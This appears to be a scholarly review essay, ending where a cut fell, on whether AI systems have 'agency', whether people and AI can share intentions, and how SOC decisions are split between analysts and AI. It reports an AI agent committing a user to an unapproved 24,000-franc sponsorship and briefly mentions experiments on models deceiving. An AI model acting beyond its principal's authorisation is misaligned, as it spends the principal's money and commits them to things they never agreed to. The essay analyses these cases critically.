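1. To be an agent is to be accountable to others, who may praise or blame what one does and may recognise a right or a duty to do it.
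2. Whether others treat something in this way varies with the observer and the setting, so agency does not belong to an individual by itself.
3. Only something that belongs to an individual by itself could increase or decrease in that individual.
4. Agency is therefore not a quantity, and it is confused to say that AI models have "increasing agency".
5. The confusion is convenient for companies, because people may blame the "agent" for a failure and not its developers.

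The third step is implicit, but the fourth does not follow without it. Some of the support for the first two steps comes from grammar. In languages with ergative case, speakers mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Alessandro Duranti found that such marking in Samoan can show whom a speaker regards as an agent. English speakers can leave the agent out, as in "the rock was thrown". This is good evidence that people attribute agency and that linguists can observe them doing it. It doesn't show that agency is only what people attribute, because attributions can be wrong, as when people attribute guilt to someone who is innocent.

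To find out how AI researchers use the word "agency", Timaite and Castelle searched Google Scholar, followed citations in both directions and chose a few influential definitions. They scored six definitions from the mid-1990s against six features. Three were Enfield and Kockelman's abilities of control, design and anticipation. The other three concerned accountability: being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having a duty to act. Five definitions located agency in an individual and included only control and design. Cristiano Castelfranchi's was the exception, since he also expected agents to anticipate each other and return favours.

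AI researchers at the time knew of another approach. In a 1997 introduction to software agents, Jeffrey Bradshaw distinguished an "ascriptive" view, in which the same program may be an intelligent agent to one person and a dumb program to another, from a "descriptive" view, which lists the properties an agent must have. He reported that many researchers found the descriptive view more acceptable.

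Timaite and Castelle find the same preference in recent papers on language models. In 2023, Chan and colleagues wrote about the harms of "increasingly agentic" systems, and OpenAI called "agenticness" a potentially helpful property in a white paper. Timaite and Castelle think experiments on deception go further. Some researchers tell a model in the prompt that it wants to achieve a certain goal, then report that it deceives. Timaite and Castelle reply that these researchers have already cast the model as someone who must follow instructions and can foresee how others will react, so it is unsurprising that the researchers find an agent.

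Because they chose the definitions as typical examples, their grid shows that influential papers left accountability out, but not how many papers did. Their charge that the 1990s definitions are incoherent also depends, as they acknowledge, on accountability being fundamental to agency. A roboticist who wanted to know whether a machine could cross a room without help did not need a theory of blame, and could have replied that "agent" was just a convenient word.

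### What the argument leaves standing

The third step is the weakest, because a status can come in degrees. A learner driver may drive with an instructor, a qualified driver may drive alone, and a bus driver may carry fifty passengers. Other people grant these permissions and can withdraw them, yet it makes sense to say the bus driver has a wider licence than the learner. If agency is a licence, as Anicker and colleagues say, an AI system could gain more of it.

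Timaite and Castelle could answer that widening a licence is different from increasing an amount. They use "commensuration", a term from the sociologists Espeland and Stevens, for turning differences of kind into differences of size. The right to query a device register and the right to disconnect a device differ in kind, and no obvious unit measures both. This is a good argument against a single scale of agency, but not against every comparison.

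The argument has even less force against claims about autonomy. Suppose last year's AI system stopped after five lookups and asked the analyst what to do next, while this year's completes twenty and writes the report. The system now does more without supervision, regardless of who counts as the agent or who answers for the result. Many people who say that AI has "increasing agency" mean something like this. "Agency" is a poor word for it, but their claim may well be true, and changing the word would not remove the risks they describe.

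A defender can reply that even these figures are relational. Timaite and Castelle point out that recent proposals define levels of AI autonomy by how much control a person keeps. They object only when the proposals treat "full autonomy" as a property a system could attain. If the head of the SOC required approval for every lookup, the AI system would advance one step at a time, although nobody had changed the software. If analysts approved each step without reading it, the records would show close supervision that did not exist. Somebody also has to set the task and decide what counts as finishing it.

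This reply is correct, but measurement is still possible. A car's fuel consumption depends on the road and the driver, and testers publish useful figures by holding both constant. A measure of autonomy likewise needs a stated task, set of permissions and form of supervision. Without them, a figure for an AI system's autonomy is of little use for predicting how it will work in a particular office, and Suchman and Weber's warning against treating autonomy as an intrinsic capacity is justified.

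The fifth step, about blame, is a prediction and should be judged separately. Companies have an incentive to blame a product that cannot dispute the charge, and Timaite and Castelle call avoiding liability this way "agency washing". But they also cite experimental research by Stuart and Kneer which suggests that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for another human to hold accountable. Kenton and colleagues, in a 2021 paper that called language models "agents", attributed the harms to designers who had specified the system badly. So people can call a system an agent and still blame its makers, though Timaite and Castelle complain, perhaps rightly, that the word is then hollow.

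Their remedy is for regulators to decide what an AI system may do and who answers for it, as California has done by granting and revoking permission for self-driving cars. This could work whether or not agency is a quantity.

### Scientists arranging who judges

If people grant agency, researchers can observe them doing it. In *Reassembling Agency* (2025), a Swedish article on AI in science, Lee uses the verb "agencing" for the work scientists do when they arrange which judgments humans and machines will make, and when they argue about which arrangement is good. Lee draws on actor-network theory but pays more attention to what scientists prefer. Lee bases the concept on interviews, documents and observations in the biosciences since 2011, and describes three styles of agencing.

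In the "concentrated" style, scientists study a few specimens closely. One group studies how animals regrow limbs by amputating limbs from a handful of anaesthetised animals, photographing the regrowth daily and building 3D models from scans. These scientists trust data because they know each animal, and they fear that an algorithm will "massage" the data until it is useless.

Laboratories use the "panoramic" style when they have too many samples for anyone to know individually. Their staff rely on algorithms to remove noise that the machines introduced and to make the samples comparable. They often import these algorithms from other laboratories, so they also adopt other people's decisions about what counts as noise.

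In what Lee calls the "emergent" style, scientists train a machine learning model to find patterns they have not specified. They judge it by its predictions on a "ground truth" dataset, a set of cases whose answers they accept as correct. One computer scientist told Lee, admitting some exaggeration, that about 85% of machine learning work is on data. Scientists using this style leave the model to find the patterns, but they still choose the data and the measure of success.

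Lee concludes that human judgement moves rather than disappears when a laboratory adopts AI. Biologists must still interpret the results, and quantitative researchers have relied on data collected elsewhere since the early days of statistics. He accepts that the work changes, since a scientist who works on data from another continent cannot know the specimens in the old way. The three styles are deliberately simplified ideal types, and some of the scenes combine several conversations. The styles and scenes therefore show what scientists argue about, but not how common each style is or whether AI has left less room for judgement overall.

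Lee writes about finding out which actors have the most room for choice. It seems reasonable to treat this as a matter of degree. A biologist who can inspect every animal has more room to disagree with a result than one who receives a cleaned data table.

### An agent that had not earned its place

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied teams that had to decide how to treat an AI system that acted on its own initiative. The system, "Team Agent", ran in more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months and produced over 11,000 responses. It had its own account, as a colleague would, and could post in team chats, file software bugs, schedule meetings and comment on documents without being asked. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. Most were software engineers, and they had used the system for between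 one week and five months.

Users disagreed about what the agent was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". A user on another team said it was not a teammate, because teammates are human. When, in a large channel, an engineering lead told the agent to stop talking, it wrote to him privately that it would have preferred to hear this offline. The lead was impressed and shared the message, and a colleague concluded that the agent had feelings. Another user was alarmed when the agent privately criticised the tone of a teammate's sarcastic joke.

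The disputes correspond fairly closely to the three kinds of accountability in Timaite and Castelle's grid. The users praised and blamed the agent, though one of them could not tell where, if anywhere, it stored a request to talk less. They argued about its rights, as some wanted it to challenge them like a good programme manager, while others said only a manager should give personal feedback. They also held it to duties, and one said people patiently explain things to a junior colleague but expect an agent to be useful at once.

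Several users wanted the agent to earn its freedom to act. One compared it to a new employee, who gets easy tasks first and harder ones after doing those well. Another said the agent had "asserted" its space rather than earned it, and that "earned agency" might be more acceptable. One team kept it to low-stakes tasks inside its own chat, where colleagues could correct mistakes. These users saw agency as something a team grants in stages, which supports the idea of a social licence and counts against the claim that agency cannot increase.

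Team Agent had difficulty earning trust because its abilities were so uneven. It could find an obscure bug by a route that one user thought no human would have tried, yet it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. People who debug well usually also know whom not to bother, so colleagues can judge one ability from the other, but colleagues could not do this with Team Agent.

Who had granted the licence also mattered. The developers had made the agent's private messages optional, with a list of people it could contact. One user who received such messages could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. Qadri and colleagues suggest this may depend on how a team's administrator sets up and explains the list. A user who felt the agent had been "thrust upon us" judged everything it did more harshly, while teams that saw it as their own experiment forgave a lot.

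The developers had instructed the agent to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate. Some of the agency people attributed to it therefore came from its design. This gives Timaite and Castelle some support, since a company can encourage people to see a system as an agent. But many users noticed the attempt and disliked it, and the praise and emojis put some off entirely.

Qadri and colleagues propose a new category for AI agents, the non-human organisational actor, and reject both "tool" and "teammate". Such an actor can take initiative but has no experiences and nothing at stake in its relations with colleagues. They recommend widening its permissions gradually and making clear who is responsible for what it does. Their evidence is what users said about one agent at one company, where many people were keen to try new technology. All the researchers work for Google, and they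 include the agent's developers, although those who ran the interviews did not help build it. The study is better evidence of which kinds of dispute arise than of how often they arise.

One of its findings is awkward for the view that agency is only a matter of attribution. A user described asking for help in a team chat, where the agent replied first. The human teammates then said nothing because they assumed that someone was dealing with it. "They're not helping me at all," the user said of the agent. The teammates had treated the agent as the one acting, but the problem remained unsolved. Anicker and colleagues could say that the team was wrong about the agent's abilities and that monitoring a licence exists to catch such errors. But monitoring would have caught this one only if someone had checked whether the user got an answer.

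## Whether a person and an AI system can intend something together

Philosophers of action use "shared agency" more narrowly than sociologists do, to mean people acting together on purpose, as when two friends paint a house. Strangers on a crowded pavement also adjust their paths to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together. Most philosophers explain the difference by saying that the friends share an intention, though they disagree about what a shared intention is. If an analyst and an AI system can share one, they may have investigated the Cloudflare tunnel together; otherwise, the analyst investigated it using unusually capable software.

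### Plans that mesh

Michael Bratman explains shared intention in terms of ordinary individual planning. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022), his example of individual planning is a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan gives him a reason to buy an air ticket and rules out flying to Paris instead, but he can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. Rational planners work out the means in time, keep their plans consistent with each other, and do not reconsider them without new information.

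Suppose two human analysts share an intention to investigate an alert. Bratman's account has five conditions:

1. Each intends that the two of them investigate the alert.
2. Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention, which excludes forcing the other to take part.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans mesh, so that neither plan blocks the other, and that they respond to each other as they go.
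4. Each will keep this intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open, so each can know it about the other.

Bratman claims that these conditions are sufficient for shared intention, but he allows that some other psychological mechanism could also produce it. An AI system that fails one of the conditions might therefore still share an intention, but anyone who argues that it does would have to say what replaces the missing condition.

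Bratman also limits the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008), a duet qualifies but an orchestra with a conductor does not. An analyst who can discard an AI system's draft has at least as much authority over the system as a conductor has over an orchestra. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) sets out an extension to hierarchies that Scott Shapiro has suggested. Bratman's first condition still applies in this extension. In addition, the person in charge intends the subordinate to adopt orders as part of a plan, the subordinate intends to adopt them, and both know this.

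### The tunnel investigation, condition by condition

The AI system most easily meets the requirement that plans mesh. It looks up addresses and drafts a report, the analyst judges the case, and neither interferes with the other. Plans can fail to mesh even when the goal is agreed. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) cites a case from the *New York Times* in which a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the goal but had not seen this means of reaching it.

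The system is also responsive up to a point. It chooses each lookup based on the last result, and it will investigate differently if the analyst rewrites its instructions. But each of Bratman's travellers also intends that the other take part, and so has a reason to help with the other's luggage. A colleague who noticed the analyst struggling with the device register would probably help, but the AI system would carry on with its lookups.

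Coordination alone does not establish a shared intention. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), language-model agents could save intermediate results in a store that they had not been told was shared. In 213 of the 215 runs where a list showed an agent an entry written by another agent, the agent went on to read such an entry. In a second implementation, this happened in 280 of 286 runs. The study measures only whether agents accessed each other's work and contains no claim that they intended to coordinate.

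Yao argues that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of cooperation because they mimic responsiveness, interlocking plans and persistence without forming intentions about a "we" or taking part in common knowledge. Yao may be too generous about persistence. An AI system that keeps track of a long conversation persists in one sense, but Bratman's condition is that each partner would stop if the other did. If an analyst working on a report with the system lost interest halfway through, the system would still finish the report. A programmer could easily make it stop whenever someone closes the ticket, but few people would say this gave it a commitment to the analyst.

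Whether the system intends anything depends partly on one's theory of mind. Köhler assumes functionalism, the view that a state is an intention if it plays the right causal role, whatever it is made of. He quotes three conditions for agency from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit: an agent has states that represent its environment, states that specify how the environment should be, and a capacity to act when the two do not match. Köhler thinks even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, meets them. The SOC's system probably does too, since it registers what the databases return and keeps querying them until it has enough for a report.

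But an agent in this sense may still not intend that *we* do something. Köhler imagines a passenger in a self-driving car. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car intends to reach an address. The car does its job just as well if neither intends that they drive there together. Likewise, the SOC's system needs only the goal of completing a report. This objection is better than the claim that software has no mind, because it applies even if software has one. It does not quite prove Köhler's conclusion, though, because it assumes that Bratman's conditions are necessary.

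Common knowledge is one-sided at best. The analyst can read the AI system's instructions and logs, but the system has no access to the analyst's thoughts and could not find out if the analyst stopped reading its drafts. An engineer could add to the system's instructions that it works jointly with an analyst, but we would then need to know whether this changed how it investigated or only how it phrased its reports.

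### What partners owe each other

Margaret Gilbert's account of acting together centers on the obligations between the participants. Her example in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) is José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta is entitled to demand an explanation and rebuke him, but a bystander is not. He needs her agreement to drop out without fault. Yet each might secretly hope that they never arrive, and José might be planning to complain about his knee to get out of the walk. Gilbert concludes that two people can have a goal together that neither has personally.

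She explains this with the idea of joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which roughly means acting as a single person with that goal would. They become committed by openly expressing their readiness, in conditions of common knowledge, and normally neither can cancel the commitment alone. Because both made it, each has the standing to hold the other to it. The obligations it creates are not moral ones, so two thieves can owe it to each other to do their parts in a robbery even though neither should commit it.

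Bratman accepts that such obligations are common but thinks that shared intention can exist without them. He imagines musicians who have read Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing, yet still play a string quartet together. In her reply, *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, Gilbert objects that people can cancel their personal intentions at will, so it is unclear what would keep an arrangement built from them stable. Kopec and Miller (2018) offer counterexamples to Gilbert's own account in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*.

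The AI system fits Gilbert's account much less well than Bratman's. The analyst can stop an investigation without anyone's agreement. If the system skips a lookup, the analyst may complain to its builders, but it is hard to see how the system itself owed the analyst anything. The system also lacks the standing to rebuke an analyst who closes the ticket without reading the draft. Köhler argues that only agents with the capacities needed for moral responsibility can have obligations of Gilbert's kind, even though these obligations are not moral.

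Team Agent, an AI system, appeared to rebuke an engineering lead when it told him it would have preferred to hear his criticism in private. On Gilbert's account, this was a rebuke only if he owed the system something. Someone who treats agency as a status that people grant might say that a team could create that obligation by recognising the system as an agent. But Gilbert requires the parties themselves to express readiness to commit together, and an AI system may generate a sentence like "happy to take this on" without any such readiness.

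### Groups as agents

List and Pettit's conditions can also apply to a whole group. Gilbert speaks of "plural subjects", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, she denies that they are entities over and above individuals. Pettit has argued for group minds from a problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three analysts agree to call a tunnel harmless only if it comes from a student's device and no outside service has reported its destination. They vote as follows:

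| | Student's device? | Destination unreported? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second analyst | Yes | No | No |
| Third analyst | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each analyst's own answers are consistent. If the team bases its verdict on the majority answers to the first two questions, it will call the tunnel harmless, although two of its three members disagree. The team's view then cannot be found by counting its members' views on the verdict, which gives some reason to treat the team as an agent in its own right.

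The procedure would work the same way if one of the votes came from an AI system. A SOC could therefore be a group agent whose judgements depend partly on software, whether or not the software intends anything. The analyst and the AI system on their own are a poor candidate for a group agent, because when they disagree, the analyst's verdict replaces the one in the draft.

### Unequal partners

Small children seem to do things together with adults before they can form intentions as complex as those Bratman's account requires. Several philosophers have therefore looked for less demanding conditions for shared agency. Butterfill and Pacherie (2020), for example, describe agents who act together by tracking each other's goals, without attributing full beliefs and intentions to each other.

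Strasser and Wilby (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, extend this approach to machines. They reject Davidson's view that an agent needs a network of connected beliefs, for instance that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour, citing infants and some animals as counterexamples. They also reject John Searle's view that mental states are biological, arguing that biology may be only one way of producing agency. They propose a minimal kind of joint action, somewhere between using a tool and full social interaction, in which the human and the machine meet different conditions. An earlier article, *From tools to social agents*, also sets out minimal conditions of agency and coordination for the artificial partner. Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, consider whether future language models might be "junior participants" in such joint actions.

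The example of infants shows that Bratman's conditions may be stricter than joint action requires, but it doesn't show that any machine meets the weaker conditions. Strasser and Wilby treat it as the default that some machines can take part in joint action once the arguments against this have failed, which seems too quick. They also limit a machine's rational behaviour to the domain its designers intended. That limit suits a chess program better than a language model, which can discuss subjects as different as network logs and coffee.

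Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, first considers who sets the goal and who supervises. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks the work, they are acting together, even though the child does most of it. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car resembles the child raking leaves. It pursues a goal someone else set, follows rules, and defers to people who can stop or change it. But the car cannot defend its conduct or take responsibility for it, so responsibility falls on its human partners. He compares this to a bank robbery by an adult and a child, in which the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun.

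By this standard, the SOC's system collaborates with the analyst, because its goal comes with the ticket and the analyst can reject its report. Its builders are partners too, since they can change how it works. Nyholm says that when several people are involved, we should ask who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, and who is best placed to watch it. He does not apply his account to machines that people can no longer control.

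### The AI system as an instrument

Köhler accepts Nyholm's description of supervised agency but denies that it amounts to acting together. He points out that we already use agents as instruments, such as horses for travel and dogs for finding drugs. A police dog pursues a goal that its handler sets, under the handler's supervision, yet we can explain the handler's responsibility without assuming that dog and handler share an intention. A trainer must prepare the dog properly and warn about its dangers, and a handler must use it with care. Köhler applies similar rules to people who build and use AI.

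The instrument view therefore does not require software to be as passive as a hammer. It also handles the SOC case more simply than Nyholm's view, because it gives the same answer about who is responsible without having to show that any collaboration took place. Köhler's comparison will be less convincing to people who think that a handler and a dog really do search together, as dog handlers may.

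If the AI system is only an instrument, the analyst should be able to say what they are doing and why. Elizabeth Anscombe called this practical knowledge, which people who act intentionally have without needing to observe themselves. Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, argue that AI tools can weaken this knowledge. They imagine a man who has an AI tool draw part of a robot. When asked why he shaded the arm that way, he can only say that the tool did it.

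People who work together can act without knowing every reason for what they do. A sailor in a storm may haul a rope without knowing the captain's whole plan. Zhang and Varshney follow Ben Laurence in calling this "epistemic deferment", because the sailor can rely on someone who knows what the crew is doing and why. They argue that an AI system cannot take the captain's place because it lacks consciousness, and so cannot recognise us or exchange reasons with us. They acknowledge that this argument needs stronger philosophical support and that their recommendations for designers need testing.

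The argument applies better to the drawing than to the tunnel alert. An analyst who closes the ticket because students often run tunnels can say exactly what they are doing and why, but one who closes it because the draft labeled the tunnel "harmless" has to go back to the draft to explain why it is harmless. Even without AI, the analyst would have to look up facts such as who owns the device, so getting them from a draft takes away no practical knowledge.

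### What would have to be true of a system

For Bratman's kind of shared intention, the AI system's work would have to be guided by a goal that includes the analyst's part in the investigation. Engineers could look for evidence of this by telling the system midway that the analyst had already identified the device's owner, then having the analyst abandon the ticket. A system that shared the intention would skip the redundant lookup, and would stop or ask whether to continue once the analyst had left. It should also adapt in situations that nobody had written a rule for. Even then, this behavior would show that the system has an intention only if functionalism or something like it is true. If Searle is right that intentions are biological, no such test could show that software has them.

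Gilbert's account requires more, because the system would have to be able to owe the analyst its part and hold the analyst to theirs. An analyst who wanted to abandon a joint investigation would normally need the system's agreement. Nyholm's description of a responsible agent suggests that one place to start is whether the system can understand criticism and then change course or defend what it did. Language models can already produce replies that look like this, so the replies alone cannot show whether a system has this ability.

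Minimal joint action requires less of the system, but its defenders should show that calling the work "joint" explains something that the analyst's intentions and the system's own goal do not. If it doesn't, the instrument view is enough. It seems to be enough for the fifteen tunnels, since the system could have produced the same drafts for an analyst who never opened them.

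## How decisions are divided between people and AI systems

Even if an AI system is only an instrument, somebody has to choose which parts of the work to give it. Closing a tunnel alert looks like one decision, but it has at least seven steps. At a university they might go like this:

1. Setting the aim. University leaders and the head of the SOC settle what the team should protect and how much disruption to students they will accept.
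2. Writing the procedure. An engineer writes the detection rule that matches tunnel names, and the team writes the AI system's standing instructions.
3. Gathering evidence. The AI system chooses lookups from the functions its builders have allowed.
4. Reaching a verdict. The AI system drafts "uncertain" and the analyst changes it to "harmless".
5. Choosing an action. The analyst closes the ticket instead of escalating it.
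6. Carrying it out. The ticket software records the closure. Leaving a tunnel open takes no more work than that, but blocking one might need a network engineer.
7. Reviewing it. A senior analyst rereads a sample of closed tickets, or nobody does.

A different person or system therefore decides at almost every step. The analyst makes the final decision on the verdict, but an engineer who never saw the ticket determined that a verdict would be needed. Other professions divide decisions similarly. In a benefits office, legislators set the aim, officials write the eligibility rules, a scoring model may pick the applications that get a second look, and a caseworker signs the letter.

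Some decisions are effectively made before an analyst reviews the case. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which security operations center (SOC) teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Ignoring an alert has the same result as judging it harmless, so whoever set the size of the team or ranked the alert near the bottom of the queue affected the outcome more than any analyst did.

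*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, by Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, divides the work of a security operations centre more finely, into 29 functions. It treats identifying possible responses, estimating the impact of each, selecting one and executing it as separate functions. It also classifies each function by how much thought and attention it takes and who has to take part. It classes maintaining detection rules and selecting a response as slow work for a group, and triggering a rule or executing a response as work that takes one person little effort. Software can therefore take over blocking an address more easily than deciding when to block one. The classification is a judgement based on current practice, expert review and earlier literature, not a measurement of analysts at work.

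### Who writes the procedure and who selects the action

Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, concentrate on two of these steps: developing a procedure, which they call a protocol, and selecting an action. They argue that recent technologies differ from earlier ones because they can exercise "intentionality" over either step. Their term for the shared capacity of people and technologies to produce an organisation's actions is conjoined agency, and it has four forms:

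| Form | Who develops the procedure | Who selects the action | Security example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | People | People | An analyst writes a search of the logs, runs it and decides what to do about the results |
| Arresting | People | Technology | An engineer writes a rule for blocking addresses, and software applies it at three in the morning |
| Augmenting | Technology | People | A model learns from old tickets which alerts deserve attention, and an analyst decides what to do about them |
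| Automating | Technology | Technology | A system learns what normal traffic looks like and disconnects devices that depart from it |

An "arresting" technology keeps a routine fixed until someone rewrites the rule. For example, software applying a blocking rule will not make an exception for a professor in the middle of an online exam. An augmenting technology lets the analyst make that exception, but the analyst may be unable to explain why the model ranked the professor's laptop first. A team whose main problem is badly written rules would have reason to choose differently from one whose main problem is missing exceptions.

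We can sort most cases by asking whether a person or the technology determined the procedure and the action, without deciding whether the technology has intentions.

In the university's AI system, the form of conjoined agency depends on the action. People wrote the instructions for lookups, but the software selects each one, so the technology is arresting for that action. The analyst chooses to close the ticket, so the same software is assisting there. The four forms therefore describe parts of a decision better than whole products. They also leave out who set the aim and who reviews the result, so two SOCs could have the same form even if only one of them ever checks its closed tickets.

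Workers may not have agreed to how decisions are divided. In *Competing with smart machines*, Fisher and Fleming (2025) argue from a qualitative study of passenger train drivers that conjoined agency has a neglected dark side. They accept that partial automation is more likely than mass unemployment, but question the view that employees collaborate with smart machines rather than being subordinate to them. Driving a train is quite different from judging an alert, but the objection still applies, because a table of who does what would look the same whether analysts had asked for an AI system or their managers had imposed it.

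### Delegation in both directions

The four forms describe how people and technology divide a routine, while Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping (2021) examine how work passes from one to the other. They argue that information systems research had long assumed that people use technology as a passive tool, which fits poorly once software can start a task, take on one with vague requirements or hand one back. They propose studying delegation instead, which means giving a task, and the right to carry it out, to another person or to a system.

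On one account, delegation involves appraisal, distribution and coordination. An analyst might judge that the AI system searches the device register reliably (appraisal), give it the lookups but keep responsibility for closing tickets (distribution), and read the draft to see whether the two parts of the work fit together (coordination). A system can also delegate to a person. It may estimate that it cannot classify an alert, pass the alert to an analyst along with its findings, and wait.

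Delegation from an analyst to an AI system differs from delegation in the other direction. An analyst who hands lookups to a system had the right to do them and can take them back. When a system hands uncertain cases to an analyst, it usually has no right of its own to give away. It follows a rule that somebody wrote earlier, so in a sense the rule's author is delegating to the analyst through the software. The direction still matters in practice, because an analyst who receives cases from a system no longer chooses which ones to work on.

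Generative AI lets more people delegate to AI. Sebastian Krakowski (2025) thinks organisations have mostly treated AI as a means of prediction and efficiency, whereas generative AI can also support creative work and give more people access to AI, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' summary of his argument, *How generative AI is reshaping creativity and decision-making*. An analyst in a security operations centre can ask a chatbot for help at any step, including writing a detection rule, without anyone else in the centre knowing. The head of the centre may then have a poor idea of how the team really divides its decisions, even if the chart of official responsibilities is accurate.

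In a 2025 essay, Leonardi describes "agency loops", in which people delegate tasks to AI systems and the systems' actions then shape what people do and delegate next. For example, analysts might let a model rank their alert queue and learn from the tickets they close. The analysts work from the top and rarely reach the bottom, so the model's next version learns almost entirely from alerts that the previous version ranked highly. After a few rounds, the team has hardly any verdicts on low-ranked alerts, and so little evidence of whether the ranking is wrong. The team could weaken this loop by opening a random sample of low-ranked alerts each week, though some of that time would be wasted.

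### Automation, augmentation and collaboration

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have designed a scheme in which the system delegates to the analyst and the analyst can delegate back. *A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) describes its three modes of decision-making: automated, augmented and collaborative.

An alert first goes to a component called the rejector, which scores how closely the alert resembles the attacks the system learned from. If the score is above a threshold, a classifier names the attack and the system can respond without a person. Otherwise, the alert goes to a human expert, along with the reasons for the rejection and the classifier's best guesses. This is the augmented mode, which differs from Murray and colleagues' "augmenting" because the AI system supplies context and need not have developed the procedure. An expert who still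 cannot decide can start a joint investigation with another AI component, the collaborator. The expert can request further analyses, and the collaborator can suggest some, until the expert is satisfied.

Whoever sets the rejector's threshold determines which alerts go to people and which go to the classifier. A lower threshold sends more alerts to the classifier. The threshold is hard to set well because the rejector is trained only on familiar attacks and must estimate where unfamiliar ones begin.

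Tariq and colleagues tested the scheme on four standard datasets, three of images and one of network attacks. They withheld some categories from the AI components and others from both the AI components and a simulated expert. On the network data, the best classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false detections, was 99.5% on the attacks it had learned but 33.4% on the whole set. This drop was expected because a classifier cannot correctly name an attack it has no label for, but it shows why a system needs a way to decline to classify a case.

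Deferring to the simulated expert raised the score only to 35.2%, while adding collaboration raised it to as much as 96.2%. The higher score mostly reflects how often the experimenters assumed that collaboration works. They set the share of hard cases it would solve at 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, and about 107,000 of the roughly 112,000 unfamiliar attacks belonged to categories that the expert was designed not to recognise.

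A smaller test simulated the collaboration itself. GPT-4 played three security analysts, from novice to expert, and the AI partner with whom each discussed unfamiliar attacks. Advising caution earned half a point, and the best pairing scored 85.7%, equivalent to six correct answers out of seven. The test had only one example of each of the seven attack types, so changing a single answer could move the score by 14 percentage points. Neither experiment involved a human analyst.

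Other writers credit the A2C approach with further benefits. Mohsin and colleagues write that a prototype reduced missed incidents, and Yaich and colleagues write that it cut analysts' self-reported fatigue by 30%. These reports are weak support because both are second-hand accounts of a related 2024 article by members of the same group, and each mentions a benefit that the other does not.

Yaich and colleagues also criticize the approach for not explaining when a team should switch between modes. The version with a rejector partly answers this, because the threshold controls the switch from automation to a person. But the switch to collaboration depends on the expert noticing that they are stuck, so an analyst who is confident but wrong would never open a joint investigation.

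### Levels of autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, adapted from a standard for self-driving cars. At Level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1, the system ranks alerts or suggests actions. At Level 2, it prepares an action, such as disconnecting a server, and waits for approval. At Level 3, it acts alone and calls an analyst for exceptions. At Level 4, it manages the whole response while people audit it and set policy.

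They tie the choice of level to the task with a formula. Let C be the complexity of the task, D its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1. With weights w₁ and w₂, autonomy A is

A = 1 − (w₁C + w₂D)(1 − T).

Human involvement is the remainder, 1 − A. Trust is itself a weighted sum, which rises with the quality of the system's explanations and its track record, and falls as its outputs become more uncertain.

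For a task with complexity 0.6, risk 0.4 and trust 0.5, with both weights set to 0.5, A = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which corresponds to Level 3. If trust falls to zero, A is still 0.5, or Level 2. If trust rises to 1, A is 1 whatever the task, so a fully trusted system could shut down a hospital's servers on its own. If both weights are 1, an untrusted system doing a task of maximum complexity and risk has an autonomy of −1, which is impossible. The formula reflects the sensible general idea that autonomy should decrease with risk and increase with earned trust, but it is unsuitable for choosing a team's level.

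A single number is also a poor summary of a decision with seven steps. The university's AI system chooses its own lookups but cannot close tickets, and an average would not accurately describe its autonomy at either step. Yaich and colleagues similarly say that autonomy varies between the phases of one task. They propose four roles for AI agents, from an assistant that only advises to an "operator" that decides and acts within limits, so that a SOC can use different roles for different functions. They have not yet tested the proposal.

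Mohsin and colleagues tested an AI assistant, CyberAlly, in a simulation of a seaport's computer systems. A team of ten defended the port against a team of four, who attacked its depth sensors, iron ore conveyor belt and autonomous trains. At first the defenders checked all of CyberAlly's output. By the last scenario, CyberAlly managed most routine work alone, though the defenders sometimes had to reverse blocks it had made by mistake. Mohsin and colleagues report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

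The researchers describe no control group, so some of the gain may have come from defenders getting better at the exercise. CyberAlly had also learned from data collected in the same series of exercises, which would help it more there than in an unfamiliar SOC. The researchers did not use their formulas to calculate autonomy or trust, so the exercise provides some evidence about the assistant but very little about the rule for choosing levels.

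Such gaps are common in this field. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) graded 87 studies by where researchers had tested their systems. Only a small number had evidence from working security operations centers, and most of the evidence came from public datasets, simulations or more limited tests. The schemes are therefore more useful for describing how work is divided than for proving that one division is better.

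### When delegation with checking saves time

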